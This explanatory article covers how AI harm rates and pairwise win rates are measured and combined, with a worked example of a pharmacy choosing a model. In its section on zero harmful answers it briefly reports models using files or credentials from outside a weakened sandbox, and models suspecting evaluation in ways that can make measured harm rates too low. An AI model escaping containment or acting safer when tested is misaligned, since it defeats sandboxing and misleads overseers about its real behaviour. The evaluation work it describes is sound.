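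Most of the difference came from illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added to the test. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of these requests and Opus 4.6 on fewer than 5%. If the true figures were 25% and 5%, and the category made up 7% of the test, it would account for almost the entire gap, and both models would have a harm rate of about 0.4% on everything else. Doubling the category's share to 14% would raise Mythos Preview's overall harm rate to about 3.9% without any change in the model. The overall harm rate therefore depends on how many prompts the developer includes from each category.

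For the same reason, harm rates from different cards may not be comparable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a harmless response rate of 99.78%, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on that model's card. Mythos Preview's rate of harmful answers was ten times as high, but on a later test that included an additional category. The fair comparison for Mythos Preview is with Opus 4.6, which Anthropic scored on the same revised test.

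System cards also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, so readers can identify a model that gets a low harm rate by refusing everything. Mythos Preview, the newer model, refused 0.06% of such requests, and Opus 4.6 refused 0.71%. Mythos Preview was therefore more willing to answer in general, which helped users with harmful requests as well as those with harmless ones.

A model's harm rate depends on its set-up as well as on the prompts. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives written safety instructions, than through the API without them. A company that builds its own product on the model can't assume it will get the same harm rate as claude.ai.

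A model can also do well in conversation and worse when it acts for a user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on the standard harmlessness tests as broadly comparable to those of Opus 5. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent, a system that carries out tasks with software tools. Without the extra safeguards it has in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

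### Voters who became harder to satisfy

A Chatbot Arena voter who chooses "both are bad" has no fixed written criteria to refer to, only a personal idea of what is acceptable, and that idea seems to change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Every vote compared two models that stayed the same throughout, either dated versions that a developer had promised not to change or open models with fixed parameters.

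The study describes each vote with a threshold model. A voter perceives two answers as having quality q_a and q_b, and accepts an answer only if its quality is at least *r*. The voter chooses "both are bad" when

max(q_a, q_b) < r

Suppose the answers have qualities of 6 and 5. A voter with a threshold of 4 picks the first answer. If the threshold rises to 7, the voter rejects both, although neither answer has changed and the first is still better. The voter also rejects both if the threshold stays at 4 but they read more closely, notice more flaws and perceive the answers as a 3 and a 2.

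For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18). The mean share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both mid-2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra votes came from people who would otherwise have picked a winner, while the share of ordinary ties hardly changed.

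Over the 7.4 months of 2024 data, "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points, but the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend (95% confidence interval for the change, −1.9 to +1.9 points). Voters had become no worse at telling which model was stronger.

Comparisons were less steady in 2023. The stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few early models. It levelled off in December. The rise of 1.71 points a month also mostly describes 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. From May 2023 to August 2024, the estimated rise for a fixed pair was 17.8 points, or about 1.2 points a month.

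A rise in "both are bad" votes could have causes other than stricter voters. People may have asked harder questions, companies may have run the same models with different settings, or changes to the website may have encouraged people to click that button. Chen and colleagues tested each explanation by repeating the analysis on votes where that cause should have less effect.

| Votes or adjustment | Monthly rise in "both are bad" votes, in points |
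|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged models | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, content, difficulty and length | 1.57 |
| Easy, single-message prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated models from OpenAI and Anthropic only | 1.41 |
| Open models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers stayed the same length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between any two changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
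| Same voter judging the same pair over a month apart | 2.30 |

The rise appeared in every case. Answer length is a useful check because new instructions or output limits often change it, although a company could change a model's settings without affecting length. To check the website, the researchers used its public code history, which recorded 56 changes to the voting page. The share of "both are bad" votes did not jump more at the major changes than on other dates.

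The test of prompts is the least conclusive because the voting records label each prompt but omit its text. A standard assumption is that no description of the prompts could explain more than 2.6% of the variation in votes. Under that limit, unrecorded differences between prompts would need to matter 36 times as much as the recorded ones to explain the whole rise. If the limit is 10%, they would need to matter only 2.7 times as much. Following identical prompts would be the best test. Prompts that recurred often showed a similar rise of 1.61 points a month, but they had so few votes that it could be chance.

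The last two rows of the table show that an influx of stricter voters can't fully explain the change on Arena, because the same voters also became stricter. People who arrived a month later were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote, so they had probably raised their standards before they came to the site. Voters weren't harsher in the battle right after they met a very strong model, which suggests that standards adjust gradually.

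Across all models on the site, including new ones, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Over the same period, the average Elo rating of models on the site rose by 245 points, and a typical model of August 2024 would be expected to score 78% against one from May 2023. Voters' standards rose enough to offset this improvement, so the share of "both are bad" votes would wrongly suggest that AI assistants hadn't improved. If evaluators code these votes as ties, the rise in standards also pulls win rates toward 50%.

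The study doesn't establish why standards rose. Better models may have raised people's expectations, but the average strength of the models on Arena increased at an almost constant rate, so the data can't separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. The votes end in August 2024, so they don't show whether standards are still rising. The records identify voters by network address, which several people can share and one person can change. The voters also chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and the general public's standards may not have changed at the same rate.

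A "both are bad" vote also judges a pair of answers. If voters use the button as intended, each model must give unacceptable answers at least as often as the pair gets this vote, but the vote doesn't record bad answers that were paired with good ones.

Standards can also fall. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where feedback scores rose sharply without a matching improvement in the work. They did not study harm labels, and a judge who follows a detailed definition of harm may drift less than a voter with no instructions. But harm rates from 2023 and 2026 are safely comparable only if the definition and the people or model applying it stayed the same.

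### Raters, requests and scales

Two people can also mean different things by the same score on the same day. Suppose one rater gives a decent answer a 6 out of 7 and another gives it a 4. If the first mostly rates model A and the second mostly rates model B, A can lead by almost two points when the models are equally good. Having every rater score both models equally often removes this bias from the gap between them, but we still don't know whether the models' average score should be nearer 4 or 6.

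Evaluators can subtract each rater's average from that person's marks. This corrects for lenient and strict raters, but the adjusted marks no longer show how good a rater thought the answers were overall, only which ones the rater liked more than others. Elo scores have the same limitation. Raters also spread their marks differently. If one uses the whole scale and another stays between 4 and 6, the first has more influence on the gap between two models.

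Ratings also depend heavily on the request. In Landesberg's 5,000-prompt test, differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's ratings and 81% of the variation in the reference scores. The correlation between the two was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. GPT-5 was thus better at recognizing which requests would get good answers than at judging which answer to a given request was better. Even with the same judge, an average rating of 80 on one set of prompts and 70 on another could mean that the second set was harder.

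A judge offered a finer scale doesn't necessarily give finer ratings. GPT-5 used so few of the numbers from 0 to 100 that when Landesberg rounded its ratings to 20 levels, the number of ties and the quality of the resulting choices hardly changed. A judge with the same impression of a response may also rate it 7 on a scale of 1 to 10 but 85 on a scale of 0 to 100. Evaluators who change the scale therefore need to use examples to set a new pass mark rather than multiply the old one by ten.

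Scores that bunch at the top of a scale make large differences look small. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* gives a harmless response rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 97.27% for Opus 4. That is an increase of only 1.49 percentage points, but the harm rate fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%. The commentary on Opus 4.5 calls the test saturated at 99.78%, with almost no room left to improve. A harder set of prompts would separate the models again, but readers couldn't compare the new harm rate with the old one.

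### What zero harmful answers can show

Even with a perfect judge and a fixed definition of harm, a small test can't show that harm is very rare. A model that answers 1% of prompts harmfully has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of answering 300 prompts without harm. So if a test of 300 prompts finds no harmful answers, evaluators can rule out harm rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

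For a test of *n* prompts with no harmful answers, the upper limit p satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives a limit of about 3/n. Ruling out a harm rate above 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 prompts without a harmful answer, and ruling out one above 0.01% takes about 30,000. If a model gives one harmful answer to 300 prompts, its measured harm rate is 0.33%, but the upper limit is about 1.6%.

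The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If evaluators wrote ten versions of each of 30 requests, a model that handles one version safely will probably handle the other nine safely too. In the worst case, the 300 prompts provide only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

Errors by the judge matter more when harm is rare. If a model's true harm rate is 0.2%, and the judge catches every harmful answer but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rate is 1.2%, and five out of six flagged answers are harmless. People can correct much of this error by checking every flagged answer, but to find harmful answers that a judge missed, they also need to check a sample of the unflagged ones.

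Small differences between harm rates need the same caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic gave models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the tasks and Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3%, a difference of about four tasks, which is well within chance. The older Mythos 5 did so in 39%, and the drop from that rate is far too large to be chance. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, because most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox.

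An assistant with a low harm rate on test prompts can still give harmful answers to people who keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Real attackers also change their requests after each refusal, so they soon send prompts unlike the ones the evaluators tested.

The model may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, its measured harm rate will be too low, and running more prompts of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

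## How can comparisons and absolute scores be used together?

Evaluators can combine comparisons with absolute scores by measuring the reference model's harm rate, keeping unchanged models in the test, checking answers for safety before comparing them, or comparing models with professionals. Each method requires extra judgments and can fail in a different way.

### A reference with a known harm rate

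Evaluators can turn a harmlessness win rate into a harm rate if they know how often the reference model gives harmful answers. Let *b* be the reference model's harm rate and *a* the harm rate of the model they are testing. If the judge looks only at harm, the earlier formula for a model's win rate *w*, with ties as half, can be rearranged to give

a = b + 1 − 2w

The evaluators first label each of the reference model's answers as harmful or harmless, which gives *b*. The judge then compares the new model's answers with them, and the formula uses *b* and the resulting win rate to calculate the new model's harm rate. If the reference model is never harmful and the new model has a win rate of 45%, the new model's harm rate is 0 + 1 − 0.9, or 10%. On 1,000 prompts, this model would lose 100 comparisons and tie 900, and the 95% margin of error for its harm rate would be about 1.9 percentage points.

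The formula is mainly useful when the comparisons already exist. If evaluators have compared each of 20 models with the same reference model on 1,000 prompts, they can convert all 20 win rates by labelling 1,000 answers instead of 20,000.

The calculation fails if *b* was measured on different prompts from the win rate. Suppose the reference model is harmful on 5% of an old set of prompts and 15% of a harder new set, and the new model is harmful on 10% of the new set. The new model's win rate on the new set is 52.5%, but the formula with the old *b* gives it a harm rate of zero instead of 10%.

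It also fails if the judge considers anything besides harm. In the example with the 45% win rate, both answers are harmless on 90% of prompts. If the judge prefers the new model's style and gives it a win instead of a tie in 5% of those cases, its win rate rises to 47.25% and its calculated harm rate falls to 5.5%, just over half the true 10%. A large bias can make the calculated harm rate negative, which shows that something is wrong. To detect a smaller bias, evaluators need to label a sample of the new model's answers directly.

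### Unchanged models judged alongside new ones

Chen and colleagues, who found that Arena voters had become stricter, also tested a way to remove this drift from absolute verdicts. For each model, they:

1. took the votes on all pairs of unchanged models that did not include it;
2. estimated from those votes how much the share of "both are bad" verdicts had shifted in each month;
3. subtracted that shift from the verdicts on the model's own pairs;
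4. measured the trend that remained.

For example, suppose the share of "both are bad" votes on a model's pairs rises from 18% in January to 25% in June, while the share on the other pairs rises by 6 points. The corrected rise is 1 point.

The researchers applied the method to 18 models that had not changed, so a perfect correction would have left no trend. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 appeared to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, though three models still had a significant rise and one had a significant fall. Over a year, the correction would reduce the false rise from about 17 points to about 2.

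The correction restores the standard of the starting month, but it can't show whether that standard was sensible. It also assumes that the drift adds the same number of points for every model. The Arena votes support this assumption across the models then on the site, since the monthly rise was 1.63 points for the weakest third of pairs and 1.75 for the strongest third. But it can't hold for a model that almost never fails, because subtracting 6 points from a share of 4% gives a negative number.

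The main drawback is that the platform has to keep collecting votes on outdated models. To estimate a share near 17% to within 2 percentage points, it needs about 1,400 votes on unchanged pairs each month, and more if some events affect many votes at once.

Chen and colleagues suggest that stored pairs of prompts and answers would be a stricter check than unchanged models, which still receive new prompts. Evaluators could do the same for harm labels by mixing old answers in with new ones. If last year's raters called 50 of 500 stored answers harmful and this year's raters call 80 of them harmful, the increase comes from the raters, because the answers are the same.

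Some drift may reflect changes in what users need, and a developer who wants to satisfy today's users shouldn't remove it. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both a corrected score and a current one. They also recommend asking voters each time both which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable, instead of using one button to record both judgments.

### A safety check before the comparison

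Judges can also check whether each answer is safe, then compare the helpfulness of only those that pass. This prevents a dangerous answer from winning because it is helpful.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, scored OpenAI's models in this way. Earlier models such as o3 had learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. In one test, o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework compound from a distance, but refused a slightly blunter request for the same details. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stayed within its safety policy. The reward is

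r = h × s

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. A clearly unsafe answer earns nothing, however helpful it is. If the two scores were averaged instead, a fully helpful but dangerous answer would earn 0.5, as much as a safe answer of no help at all.

The researchers had each model answer about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times per prompt. A language model labelled each answer safe or unsafe under the policy for its topic, then rated its helpfulness from 1 to 4. A bare refusal got a 1, general safety information a 2, a partial answer or useful alternative a 3, and a full answer a 4. The researchers averaged the helpfulness ratings over the safe answers only, and reported results separately for benign, malicious and ambiguous ("dual-use") requests. A model that gave only bare refusals would be 100% safe but have the lowest possible helpfulness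 score.

GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. The two models differ in many ways besides their safety training, but a controlled comparison changed only that training. The new method improved safety on dual-use requests, left it about the same on the other two kinds, and raised helpfulness on malicious requests by more than a point. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a broader shift in research towards judging the safety of the output. Its method keeps refusals but adds explanations and safer alternatives, which would raise an answer's helpfulness on OpenAI's scale without making it less safe.

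Average helpfulness over safe answers can be misleading, because each model's average covers a different set of prompts. Suppose a test has 80 easy prompts and 20 difficult ones, and models X and Y both give safe answers rated 4 to all the easy prompts. On the difficult ones, X gives safe answers rated 2, while Y's answers are all unsafe. X's average is 3.6 and Y's is 4.0, so Y looks more helpful because its unsafe answers are excluded. A fairer method is to compare helpfulness only on prompts where both models' answers are safe, and to report how many prompts remain. In this example, 80 prompts remain and both models average 4.0.

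Yuan and colleagues also ran a human study that paired absolute safety ratings with helpfulness comparisons. For each pair of models, three to five people reviewed both answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a 2 or 3 as safe. 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's were safe. Reviewers found GPT-5 Thinking's answer more helpful 56% of the time and o3's 32% of the time. If ties count as half a win, GPT-5 Thinking's win rate was 62%.

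A reader who saw only that win rate wouldn't know that reviewers considered one in ten of the winner's answers unsafe. The reviewers compared helpfulness on every pair, so an unsafe answer could still win that comparison. They also gave an overall preference, balancing helpfulness against the risk of harm, and strongly favoured GPT-5 Thinking. This overall preference is closest to a real user's choice, but it depends on how much weight each reviewer gave to safety.

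A pass/fail label also doesn't distinguish a minor breach of policy from a dangerous one, so the researchers graded the severity of the unsafe answers. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

### Separate notes before a verdict

A judge can combine the two formats within a single verdict. In PREPAIR, a method by Jeong and colleagues, the judge writes notes on each answer alone before comparing the two. They used it to help weaker judges with pairs in which the worse answer looks better.

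The researchers report an average relative improvement of 24.48% across six judges on these adversarial pairs, or about 11 percentage points. The gains were very uneven, with GPT-4 improving by only 3 points and GPT-4o by 0.3, or one pair out of 319. On ordinary answers, PREPAIR made GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini about 3 points less accurate than plain comparison and hardly changed the results of the other two judges tested. Evaluators with a strong judge may gain little from PREPAIR.

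How much PREPAIR increases the number of judge calls depends on how often evaluators can reuse the judge's notes on each answer. For 22 models on 750 prompts, the judge writes 16,500 sets of notes. This adds about 10% to the number of calls in a round-robin, but roughly doubles it when each model is compared only with a single reference model. PREPAIR still produces only a preference, so evaluators who want to know whether the chosen answer is safe must also ask the judge to score it.

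### Comparison with a professional's work

A win rate against human work shows how a model compares with people, not just with other models. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal document or preparing a sales forecast. The professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and each task came from their real work. For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals.

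The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Its win rate would be lower if each tie counted as half a win. GPT-5 won 39.0% outright.

A win shows that an expert preferred the model's work to one professional's work on a clearly described task. It doesn't show that the work was correct or fit to use, because the professional's version may also have been poor. Other experts might have disagreed, since two graders agreed only 71% of the time. Some graders may also have recognized a model by its style, as when Grok referred to itself by name. The tasks supplied all the background a worker would need, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length.

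Work that loses a comparison can still be useful. The researchers had other experts rate the work that GPT-5 had lost with. They judged about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, another 26% bad, and about 48% acceptable but weaker than the professional's. They thought the other 23% was better than the professional's.

These absolute ratings can change the estimate of how much time the model saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional needs 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt. If the professional uses the attempt only when it beats their own work, and otherwise starts again, a task takes about 360 minutes with GPT-5, a saving of 11%. But if every win is usable, and so is every loss that experts rated acceptable or better, the professional has to redo only about 18% of tasks, and the average time falls to about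 185 minutes, less than half the original. The second estimate is optimistic, because nobody rated whether the wins were acceptable. Neither estimate accounts for catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer misses.

Human comparisons are expensive. For each model, GDPval used nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in all, and each took over an hour on average. An automated judge agreed with the experts 66% of the time, but it was less reliable on strong OpenAI models, and the researchers don't consider it a full substitute for experts. Professionals' work will also stop being a useful mid-ranked reference once models beat it nearly every time. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing it with work from stronger models, which would separate the scores again, but the scores would no longer compare models with humans.

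Recent results are less detailed. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, published in December 2026, reports that GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.5 on GDPval overall, but gives no win rates. Across 19 kinds of business department, larger gains on GDPval were associated with faster growth in the use of OpenAI's strongest models, but the correlation was 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few departments. The results tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, omit GDPval but include absolute failure rates, such as 2.4% on a computer-use safety test, compared with 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

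Results on other professional tests are much less favorable. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a top score of 12% on a benchmark that covers fields such as chip design, law and biology. This doesn't conflict with the GDPval result, because the tasks and scoring differ. A model can come close to matching professionals on one set of tasks and still fail most of another.

### An example report

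Suppose an online pharmacy wants to replace its assistant, Osprey, with one of two models, Heron and Lark. Before the test, the pharmacy decides that a new assistant must score at least 60% on a medical rubric and that the upper end of the 95% interval for its harm rate must be below 2%. The 12 March 2026 version of Osprey is the reference model. The same trained raters judge all three models in October 2026.

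| | Heron | Lark | Osprey (reference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helpfulness against Osprey, 1,000 customer requests** | | | |
| Won | 545 | 470 | – |
| Lost | 285 | 330 | – |
| Tied, both acceptable | 135 | 155 | – |
| Both bad | 35 | 45 | – |
| Win rate, all ties as half | 63.0% | 57.0% | 50% |
| **Harmlessness, 2,000 red-team prompts** | | | |
| Win rate against Osprey, ties as half | 48.5% | 50.2% | 50% |
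| Harmful answers | 84 | 18 | 24 |
| Harm rate (95% interval) | 4.2% (3.4–5.2%) | 0.9% (0.6–1.4%) | 1.2% (0.8–1.8%) |
| **Other absolute scores** | | | |
| Harmless requests refused, out of 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Medical rubric, 300 questions | 71% ± 2 | 68% ± 2 | 55% ± 2 |

If the pharmacy looked only at the comparisons, it would choose Heron. Heron's win rate on helpfulness is 6 points higher than Lark's, a lead of about 43 Elo points, and Heron stays ahead if ties are left out. Their win rates on harmlessness differ by less than 2 points, which looks like a small loss of harmlessness in exchange for a more helpful assistant.

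The harm rates reverse the decision. Heron gives harmful answers almost five times as often as Lark, and even the lower end of the interval for its harm rate is above the pharmacy's limit. The pharmacy should choose Lark, which meets both requirements. Lark also refuses few harmless requests, so its low harm rate doesn't come from refusing everything. The rubric scores are also a reason not to keep Osprey, which meets the harm limit but falls short on medical questions.

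The pharmacy can use the harmlessness win rates to check the labels. With Osprey's harm rate of 1.2% and Heron's win rate of 48.5%, the formula gives Heron a harm rate of 0.012 + 1 − 0.97, or 4.2%, the same as the direct count. If the two figures had differed by more than rounding, the pharmacy would have known that the raters were either considering something besides harm in their comparisons or applying different standards in the two tasks.

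The right choice also depends on how the pharmacy uses the assistant. If a pharmacist checked every draft before a customer saw it, the pharmacy might reasonably have set a limit of 6% instead of 2%. Both models would then pass, and the pharmacy could choose Heron for its lead on helpfulness.
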